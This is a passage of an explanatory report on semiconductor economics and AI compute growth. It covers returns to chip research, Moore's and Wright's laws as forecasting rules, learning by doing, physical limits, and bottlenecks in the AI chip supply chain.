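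As users leave general-purpose chips, the old cycle reverses. Sales grow more slowly, so there is less money to improve the chips, which gives more users a reason to leave. Costs are also rising. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a new factory costs $7 billion, and that designing a generation of chips and getting it into production costs roughly the same again. Of the 25 manufacturers that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still investing enough to do so.

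As a result, chips improve quickly for applications with a large enough market to pay for their own chips, such as deep learning, and more slowly for everything else. Electric motors also became specialized. About a century ago, Hamilton-Beach sold an $11.50 universal home motor that could drive several appliances. Motors did not improve fast enough for a single cheap design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance.

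The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 40 per cent a year, which fits the idea of a fast lane. But specialised chips still depend on the same equipment makers as other chips for smaller transistors. In Pillai's terms, specialisation raises *e* for one kind of calculation, as Nvidia's tensor cores did. Designers can keep raising it only until they run out of waste to remove.

### How much research does progress need?

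Pillai's model takes the rate of equipment innovation as given. It does not explain how much research the industry had to do to keep that rate steady. Economists study this with an idea production function, an equation that relates improvement in a technology to research effort and to the level the technology has already reached:

**growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)**

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of improvement. A positive β means that each percentage improvement takes more research than the last. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed rate indefinitely, as many theories of economic growth assume.

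Suppose that *A* grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. *R*^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of *R*, and *A*^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of *A*. For the two to cancel out,

λ × growth in *R* = β × growth in *A*

growth in *A* = (λ/β) × growth in *R* = *r* × growth in *R*

The ratio *r* measures the returns to research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate, so each doubling of cumulative research brings *r* doublings of the technology.

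### Counting researchers behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) applied this equation to Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They used the number of transistors on a processor for *A* and assumed that it doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. That is growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35), equivalent to a 41 per cent increase from one year to the next.

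For *R*, they collected the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Some of the money paid for laboratories and materials, but the conversion measures all of it in people. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers if companies pay them less.

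Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year. The rate of doubling stayed the same, so each doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version they published in 2020. The implied returns to research are

*r* = 35 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 5

Bloom and colleagues set λ to one and report a β of 0.2. Choosing another λ would not change *r*. If λ were 0.75, the same data would give a β of about 0.15, and *r* would still be 5.

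An *r* of 5 means that chip research has unusually high returns. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues find a β of 3.4, so *r* is only about 0.3. The productivity of each chip researcher still fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast. Bloom and colleagues think it did so because demand for better chips was growing in so many other industries.

The 35 per cent is the less reliable of the two inputs. It comes from a straight line drawn through more than four decades of transistor counts, and any recent slowdown would lower *r*. If transistors per chip doubled only every four years while research kept growing at 6.8 per cent, *r* would be about 2.5. The count is per chip, so it also includes any gain from making chips larger. Any contribution from research outside the chip industry, such as a discovery in materials science, makes *r* higher than the industry's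 own work would justify.

### Is exponential growth the natural baseline?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to calling this a story of ideas getting harder to find. Chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, by his count, and were some 32 million times as dense. He was responding to an early draft, which put the rise in researchers at more than 25-fold. It hardly seemed surprising to him that moving from 32 million to 64 million times the original density should take 25 times as many people as moving from one to two. (Two-year doublings would give 23 by 2017, or about 8 million, but the argument works equally well with that number.)

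Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantify the same objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). If an idea is something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold on the same data, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster by 2014. Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips but in years of life gained for medicine, which makes it hard to claim one general finding across both.

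Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because rising living standards have depended on it for more than a century. They had already written that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their answer to that narrower question holds up, but it does not support the popular reading that researchers are running out of good ideas.

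A forecaster mostly doesn't need to settle this argument, because *r* does not depend on what counts as an idea. Between 1971 and 2014 the transistor count doubled about 21.5 times and research effort doubled 4.2 times, so *r*, the ratio of the two, is about 5. DeLong would see an impressive return on research here, while Bloom and colleagues stress how quickly the research effort needed for each doubling rose.

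A harder problem with using *r* to forecast is that two quantities growing at steady rates always have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The chip data cannot show what would have happened if research had grown half as fast, and the equation's answer to that question is an assumption.

### Which research counts?

Chipmakers also do research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip. Semiconductor patents fell from three-quarters of Intel's patents in its early years to 8 per cent by 2010. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting for this.

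| R&D included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly growth | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's R&D, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8× | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and newer makers of memory and other chips | 11× | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Baseline | 18× | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All R&D of chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and newer makers of memory and other chips | 26× | 7.6% | 4.6 |
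| Intel only | 347× | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is a poor measure of the industry. Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth reflects its rise to dominance. Excluding the Intel figure, the range for *r* is about 4.6 to 7.3.

Guzey and colleagues argue that the count could be much further off. They start from the 8-fold figure and suppose that semiconductor research has spread to twice as many uses, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise in research on processors. If the most gifted engineers have also moved to software and the remaining ones have a quarter as many ideas each, there is no rise. If older, more bureaucratic firms also make each researcher half as effective, ideas appear to have become easier to find.

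They offer this to test how fragile the 18-fold figure is, and say they don't believe research effort stayed constant. The step about new uses is reasonable. The step about talent assumes a change in ability that nobody has measured. Bloom and colleagues would say that wages already allow for talent, and Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies far less than ability does. Steve Wozniak, for instance, earned only about a fifth more than the average male graduate the year he co-founded Apple. The step about bureaucracy doesn't correct the count, because if old firms need more people to make the same progress, progress has become harder for them to achieve, whatever the reason.

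These corrections raise *r*. If relevant effort rose only 4-fold, or 3.2 per cent a year, *r* would be nearly 11.

A recount on the blog Nintil points the other way. It leaves out chip designers and counts only the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, whose work bears most directly on shrinking transistors. Their combined R&D spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil gets almost the same answer when it adjusts for consumer prices instead, although its inflation figure of 55.5 per cent implies a rise closer to 10-fold. An 8-fold rise over 20 years is about 10.5 per cent a year, and with transistor counts still doubling every two years, *r* would be about 3.3. The author had suspected that Intel's inefficiency was distorting the result, but concluded that no plausible choice of firms makes research productivity constant.

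### Returns measured by performance per dollar

For AI forecasts, the relevant measure is performance per dollar. Dividing its growth rates by the same 6.8 per cent growth in research effort gives very different values of *r*. The division requires continuously compounded growth rates, so a rise of 41 per cent a year counts as 34 per cent.

| Measure of performance per dollar | Yearly rise | Implied *r* |
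|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips since 2008 (Thompson and Spanuth) | under 10% | under 1.4 |
| Intel processors, 2010–2014 (Flamm's index) | 3% | 0.4 |
| Intel processors, 2009–2013 (index of Byrne and colleagues) | 72% | 8.0 |
| Nvidia datacentre chips, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 41% | 5.1 |
| The same, without a one-time tenfold gain | 24% | 3.2 |

The two Intel rows depend on how the dispute over chip quality is resolved, and each covers only a few years, whereas *r* describes a long, steady trend.

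The Nvidia figures cover 18 years and the kind of chip used for AI, and they suggest an *r* between 3 and 5. That range assumes that research on AI chips grew as fast as chip research overall did from 1971 to 2014. If it grew faster, which is likely given how much the market has expanded, *r* is lower. Changes in Nvidia's profit margin would also alter *r*.

Some forecasts depend less on *r* than others. If research effort stayed at its current level from now on, progress would continue, but each further percentage gain would take longer. With λ equal to one, the number of years for the technology's growth rate to halve would be one divided by the earlier growth rate of research effort. At 6.8 per cent, that is about 15 years, whatever the value of *r*.

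The value of *r* greatly affects forecasts of what a large increase in research would achieve, including an increase from AI systems doing the work. If cumulative research rose tenfold, the equation implies that chips would become 100,000 times better with an *r* of 5, but only 1,000 times better with an *r* of 3, unless chips reached physical limits first.

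## How far ahead can chip progress be predicted?

Forecasters usually extend the record of chip progress with one of two simple rules. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost depend only on time:

**cost = *C*₀ × e^(−*at*)**

*C*₀ is the cost at the start and *a* is the yearly rate of decline, continuously compounded. Wright's law makes cost depend on how much the industry has produced so far:

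**cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)**

Here *x* is cumulative production and *B* is the cost of the first unit. Theodore Wright proposed the rule for aircraft in 1936. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so the cost falls by 20 per cent when *w* is 0.32. Economists call that percentage the learning rate, on the theory that factories learn from experience.

If the industry halved its output tomorrow, a forecast based on Moore's law would not change, while one based on Wright's law would predict that every future fall in cost comes later.

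### Why the two rules usually agree

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the rules coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production is *x* = *x*₀e^(*gt*). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = *B* × *x*₀^(−*w*) × e^(−*wgt*)

which is Moore's law with *a* = *wg*. Costs then fall at a steady rate over time and also by a steady percentage with each doubling of production, so the data fit both rules equally well.

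In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Sahal's claim on 51 technologies by estimating *a*, *g* and *w* separately. If Sahal was right, *a*/*g* should equal *w*, and it nearly does for computer hardware, including DRAM, the standard main memory of computers.

| | Cost decline (*a*) | Growth of cumulative production (*g*) | *a*/*g* | Wright exponent (*w*) |
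|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Yearly production is often erratic, but cumulative production grows smoothly because a single year changes the total only a little. For DRAM, the growth rate of yearly production had a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows smoothly and exponentially, its effect is almost impossible to separate from the effect of time.

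### Testing the rules on the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the rules on 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and then forecasting the years that followed. They repeated this for every possible starting year and measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost.

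Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law did almost as well. The gap between them was about a tenth of the typical variation between technologies, so the choice of rule mattered much less than how predictable the technology was. A rule combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The comparison also gave Wright's law an advantage, because the law forecasts cost at a given level of production, and a real forecaster has to predict production too. Even when Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the true future production figures in their own hindcasts, it beat Moore's law only slightly.

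Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors grew faster than in proportion to the horizon, with the square root of the error rising roughly in a straight line. For example, using solar electricity data through 2009, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

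### A ten-year band for chips

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula for forecast errors. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year cost follows the average trend from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

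Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Over *t* future years, independent shocks add up to a variance of *K*²*t*. The forecaster has also estimated the trend from only *m* past yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of *K*²/*m*. Extending a slightly wrong trend for *t* years multiplies the error by *t*, and so adds *K*²*t*²/*m*. Together:

**forecast variance = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)**

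When the horizon is longer than the record, the error in the trend becomes the larger of the two terms.

Across 53 technologies, squared forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this correlation, the formula fit the data.

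Applying this to AI chips requires a trend and a volatility. In the Nvidia data from 2007 to 2025, which cover roughly 18 yearly changes, performance per dollar rose 41 per cent a year, or 0.34 with continuous compounding. The volatility, *K*, has to be assumed. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, with *K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the rate of improvement. This gives 0.28 for AI chips, between their figures for transistors (0.24) and DRAM (0.38).

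Ten years of growth at 41 per cent a year multiplies performance per dollar by 31. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.28 × √(10 + 100/18) ≈ 1.10. Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks raises it to 1.48, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^1.48 ≈ 4.4 in either direction.

| Assumed volatility | Central forecast after ten years | Two-in-three range | 95 per cent range |
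|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (as for transistors) | 31× | 9× to 110× | 2.6× to 370× |
| 0.28 (from the rate of improvement) | 31× | 7× to 136× | 1.7× to 560× |
| 0.38 (as for DRAM) | 31× | 4× to 230× | 0.6× to 1,600× |

Under the middle assumption, the two-in-three range runs from 6 to 14 years of progress at the trend rate. It includes the 9-fold rise that would follow if performance per dollar grew by only 24 per cent a year, which is the Nvidia trend without its one-time tenfold gain.

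The band is probably still too optimistic at the lower end. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, such as nuclear electricity. A forecaster who has only part of a technology's record can't know whether it will end up in that group. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons.

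### What chip factories learn

Wright's law has a plausible mechanism in chip manufacturing. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90 per cent of the chips may be defective. Engineers use each production run to find the causes, and the defect rate can fall below 10 per cent. Each wafer then yields many more chips to sell.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured learning by doing using quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares with a model of competition. Prices alone would overstate the fall in costs, because a new chip's first maker has a near-monopoly and some of the later fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

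On average, cost fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A firm's experience included other firms' output, but at a discount:

**experience = own cumulative output + about 0.3 × everyone else's**

A firm that has made 100 million chips while its rivals have made 500 million has as much experience as if it had made 250 million chips and learned nothing from rivals. More than half of that experience comes from the rivals' production, but a firm learns about three times as much from each extra chip it makes itself as from one made by a rival. Knowledge passed between countries as easily as within them, and Japanese firms did not learn faster than others, though many Americans at the time believed they did.

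Little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two of seven cases. Because factory learning largely starts again with each generation, it is hard to base a long-run forecast on it. The 37-year DRAM record includes the gains from moving to new generations as well as those from learning to make each one, which may explain why it shows a 38 per cent fall in cost per doubling.

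### What a surge in AI chips would do

The choice of rule matters more when production departs from its usual growth, as it has for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on these chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, and the total performance of the chips sold rose about 40-fold.

Suppose cumulative output had been doubling every year while performance per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year. The Wright exponent would be about 0.5 (0.34 ÷ 0.69). Now suppose cumulative output starts to triple every year.

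| If past progress came from | Yearly growth in performance per dollar after the surge | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone (Moore's law) | 41% | 5.6× |
| Time and production equally | 56% | 9.2× |
| Production alone (Wright's law) | 72% | 15× |

The gain lasts only if the surge continues. If cumulative output triples every year for five years, it rises 243-fold, compared with 32-fold if it doubles every year.

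A forecaster also has to decide what to count as production. Output grows much faster when measured in calculations than in dollars, partly because chips have improved, which is what the rule is supposed to explain. AI chips also share factories and equipment with chips for phones and other computers. If engineers learn from all of that production, the surge in AI chips adds much less to their total experience than it would if they learned from AI chips alone.

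So far there is no clear sign of acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate of 49 per cent growth a year since 2023 is higher than the 41 per cent of the longer Nvidia record, but the difference is within the estimate's margin of error. Higher profit margins during a rush of orders could also hide an acceleration for some time.

### Cause or correlation?

A fall in price can itself raise production. In Irwin and Klenow's model, a 1 per cent fall in the price of memory chips raises sales by 1.8 per cent. If chips got cheaper entirely because of outside inventions, and buyers responded at that rate, plotting cost against cumulative production would give a Wright exponent of 1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.56. That is an apparent learning rate of 32 per cent, even though experience from production had not lowered costs at all.

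Outside progress inflates the exponent in a second way, because the rule counts all of it as an effect of experience. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Nordhaus argued that realistic exponents lie between 0 and 0.5, which would cap the learning rate at 29 per cent. The long-run exponent for transistors, 0.85, is well above that range.

Adding a time trend to the statistical model does not reliably separate the effect of production from the effect of time. When Irwin and Klenow added one, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rates for individual chips did. The rate fell from 18 per cent to 1.3 per cent for the one-megabit chip and rose from 19 per cent to 32 per cent for the four-megabit chip. Within a single generation, production and time moved together too closely to tell their effects apart.

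Better evidence comes from cases where something other than price changed production. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) uses American military production in the Second World War, when the government bought what the war required. According to a summary from INET Oxford, a research institute, production rose and then fell, so output, experience and time did not all rise together. Growing experience and outside progress accounted for roughly equal shares of the fall in costs.

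Chips may not resemble wartime goods, but an equal split would reconcile some of the figures. Halving the exponent for transistors gives 0.42, or a learning rate of about 25 per cent, which is within Nordhaus's range and close to the 20 per cent Irwin and Klenow found for memory. The evidence is thin, but it makes the middle row of the surge table a better guess than either extreme.

A similar test for chips would need a change in output unrelated to technology. In 1986 a trade agreement with the United States led the Japanese government to press its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for two generations of memory this had about the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese producers' costs. Their estimate does not separate the effect of scarce supply from that of lost learning. Researchers could separate the two by using factory records of the share of working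 chips to check whether plants that lost orders then improved more slowly than other plants. They could run similar tests using new subsidies, trade restrictions and factory accidents.

Higher production volume may also not be enough to lower costs without deliberate effort. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to work intended to raise yields and cut costs. If that is right, a surge in orders lowers costs only as far as companies assign engineers to the problem. The paper also finds that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a process out of the plant that developed it. In *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) think chip designers and suppliers carry knowledge between countries through their work with manufacturers, but caution that companies may choose to restrict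 it.

### Physical limits

Both rules assume that progress can continue in the same way, but past data cannot reveal a barrier the industry has not yet reached.

Transistors cannot keep shrinking at the old pace for another decade. In Intel's 2011 generation, half the spacing between wires was 40 nanometres. If it had kept shrinking by 30 per cent every two years, it would reach 1 nanometre, about the width of four silicon atoms, around 2032. Well before that point, current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Manufacturers can stack transistors instead. This reduces the silicon area each one uses, but every extra layer adds processing steps, so the cost of a transistor falls by less than its area does.

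Energy is another constraint. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. When engineers shrank every length by 30 per cent, capacitance fell by 30 per cent. They also used to cut the voltage by 30 per cent, which brought the energy per switch down to about a third (0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34). Voltage has since almost stopped falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrinkage cuts the energy per switch by only 30 per cent, while twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The chip therefore produces 40 per cent more heat per unit of area at the same clock speed.

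Thermodynamics sets a much lower minimum. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip, drawing 700 watts for 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over 200 million times as much. Ordinary silicon chips can't close most of that gap, because one operation involves many bits, transistors need energy well above the minimum to switch reliably, and charging the wires between them also takes energy.

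Slow progress in energy efficiency would gradually reduce the benefit of cheaper chips. The electricity to run an H100 for four years costs about $2,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 7 per cent of the chip's $30,000 price. If performance per dollar rose 31-fold while energy per operation fell only 5-fold, electricity would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chip.

Memory bandwidth is also falling further behind calculation speed. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. If the Nvidia trends up to 2025 continued for a decade, a new chip could do about 5,000. A language model writing for a single user needs only about one operation per byte, because each two-byte parameter is used for one multiplication and one addition. Companies can use more of the chip's calculation speed by serving many users at once, so that each fetched parameter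 is used in more calculations. Where they cannot, the relevant trend is bandwidth per dollar, which would rise only 2.2-fold in ten years, compared with 31-fold for calculation per dollar.

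## Why has computing power for AI grown so fast, and can it continue?

AI developers have increased their compute mainly by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Their training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

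The last two figures multiply to 5.2, close to the measured 5. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the two contributions easy to compare:

ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

Better chips contribute 0.40 of the 1.65 in annual growth of computing power, measured in natural logarithms, or about a quarter. Spending contributes the rest. Algorithmic progress at an illustrative 3-fold a year would add another 1.10. Effective compute would then grow almost 16-fold a year, and the chips' share would fall to about 15 per cent.

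The training figures cover only the leading models, while the chip figure starts three years later and covers all the main AI chips on the market, including those that only run finished models. Chips improved more slowly over a longer period. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Using that rate would cut the chips' share of physical compute growth from 24 to 18 per cent.

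Two other sets of data give similar results. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, according to Epoch AI, so better hardware accounts for 31 per cent of the growth in performance. In data on world chip sales between early 2023 and late 2025, the share from better chips was 25 per cent.

But the split changes a lot from year to year. Adding up the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales series gives these totals:

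| World sales of AI chips | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | 39 | 120 | 196 |
| Growth in spending | – | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Growth in performance per dollar | – | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| Growth in total performance | – | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Chips' share of the growth | – | 16% | 57% |

Growth in spending halved in 2025, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up for most of the slowdown. Compute will probably grow more slowly in years without a new generation of chips, unless spending starts to grow faster again.

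These percentages don't show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving. Investors might have spent less because each dollar bought less compute, or more because they needed a certain amount to compete.

### How fast does software improve?

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years works out to about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *The Price of Progress* gives about 3-fold a year. The calculation above applied that estimate to training, which is a rough assumption because the estimate concerns the cost of running a model.

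The method uses benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. The cost of running a model on a benchmark is the number of tokens (pieces of words) it reads and writes, multiplied by the price per token. A regression estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls. It includes only frontier models, meaning that no earlier model was both better and cheaper. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

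To isolate algorithmic progress, *The Price of Progress* repeats the regression for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies compete to host these models, so prices should stay close to cost. Dividing the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about 3. Like TFP, this factor is a remainder, so it includes measurement errors.

Estimates of the fall in the price of a fixed capability vary much more:

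| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Performance milestones | 9× to 900× |
| *The Price of Progress*, frontier models | Score on a benchmark | 5× to 10× |
| The same, highest-scoring group | Score on a science test | 31× |
| The same, lowest-scoring group | Score on a science test | 1.7× |

Epoch AI's range is wide partly because prices have fallen at different rates for different performance milestones. They have fallen fastest for the best performance, perhaps because developers had only just achieved it and had not yet tried to make it cheap. The figure of 900 therefore describes how fast prices fell soon after one capability was first achieved, and forecasters should not expect that rate to continue for a decade.

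The choice of unit also affects the estimates. An earlier Epoch AI study tracked the price per token, but reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so an answer can become more expensive even when tokens become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* counts every token a model uses. It also starts a year later than the Epoch AI study, after some of the steep early price cuts, and includes several times as many models per benchmark. Including models off the frontier nearly halves the rate at which prices fall. For programming, there were only 19 models, too few to rule out no progress.

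Some of the apparent software gain may come from hardware. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, systems that work through long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their calculating power had grown only 2.6-fold. The agent measure also counts memory and the links between chips. A researcher who corrects only for cheaper calculation would therefore credit part of the hardware improvement to algorithms. To support its estimate, *The Price of Progress* cites a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held fixed. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

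A range of 1.7 to 3 therefore seems reasonable for algorithmic progress, though rates could be much faster for new capabilities. The next table shows how the decomposition changes with the assumed rate.

| Assumed algorithmic progress per year | Spending's share | Chips' share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 24% | – |
| 1.7× | 57% | 18% | 24% |
| 3× | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 10× | 32% | 10% | 58% |

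Chips are the smallest contributor in every row.

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen, but users' bills have not fallen with it. The cost of running the benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and did more reasoning. Developers and their customers have spent the savings on better performance, which is one reason demand for compute keeps growing.

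### From lithography machine to power station

Making an AI chip starts with a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to produce the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that supply the logic with data. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a process called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into a data centre, which needs electricity.

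The slowest step limits the output of the whole chain. When companies expand that step, another becomes the limit.

| Step | In 2025 | From late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Not the main limit | Limit the building of new factories |
| Advanced logic | Tight, but AI could outbid other users | Becoming a main limit |
| High-bandwidth memory | Main limit for most of the year | Main limit, probably through 2027 |
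| Advanced packaging | Main limit at the start of the year | Less tight |
| Data centres | Slow to build | Slow to build |
| Power | Tight in some places | Experts disagree |

Packaging was the first serious shortage. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. That expansion eased the shortage during 2025, and memory became the main shortage instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the change to chips that need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. By the second half of 2025, four American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

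Advanced logic was less of a problem because the four designers used only about 12 per cent of it in 2025, compared with more than 90 per cent of packaging and HBM. Phones, computers and network equipment used most of the rest of the logic, so AI companies could get more by paying more. They can do this only until they have displaced most of the other customers.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates that AI compute grows about 3-fold a year and splits the growth into three factors:

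1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (taking capacity from other products) ≈ 3

More than half of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from taking capacity from other products. He expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027, which leaves little room for further increases. Without such increases, compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2) unless factories expanded faster, and he thinks the supply of lithography machines will prevent that until at least 2030.

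His estimate of when this limit arrives depends on which factories he counts. Epoch AI's 12 per cent is AI's share of all production from 3 to 5 nanometres. That share could grow 1.8-fold a year for more than three years before reaching 100 per cent. The narrower measure is more relevant to the newest AI chips, since they use the 3-nanometre process. Developers could still get more compute by continuing to buy older designs.

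In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, also expects lithography machines to become the tightest limit by 2030. He doesn't expect power to hold back American developers, and estimates that the United States will add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, is less optimistic and thinks many data centres are running late because they lack power, memory, chips or construction workers.

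The largest data centres take about two years to build, so companies must commit money long before they know what demand will be. Their power needs are also growing quickly. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so the power new chips need rises roughly in line with spending on them. If past trends continued, a single leading system would eventually need 9 gigawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

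### Supply has kept growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024. That growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, was down from about 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The total stock of AI compute has grown faster than chip sales, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. The stock was small before sales surged, so each quarter's new chips increased it by a large percentage. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

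Training compute cannot grow 5-fold a year forever if supply grows only 2.5-fold, because the largest training runs would have to double their share of the world's compute each year. Their share is still small enough to keep doubling for several years. Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. The chips sold from 2023 to 2025 are equivalent to about 22 million H100s, and at full speed they could do over a thousand times that much computation in a year. If the largest run's share doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of the world's compute in five to seven years, depending on how close to full speed the chips run.

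Developers would have trouble using that much for one run, since they need chips that they control and can link together. The growth of individual companies and sites is therefore as important as world supply. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4-fold a year. Both rates are somewhat below the 5-fold growth of training runs, so some of the difference has to come from longer runs or from using a larger share of a company's chips.

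### Better chips, dearer compute

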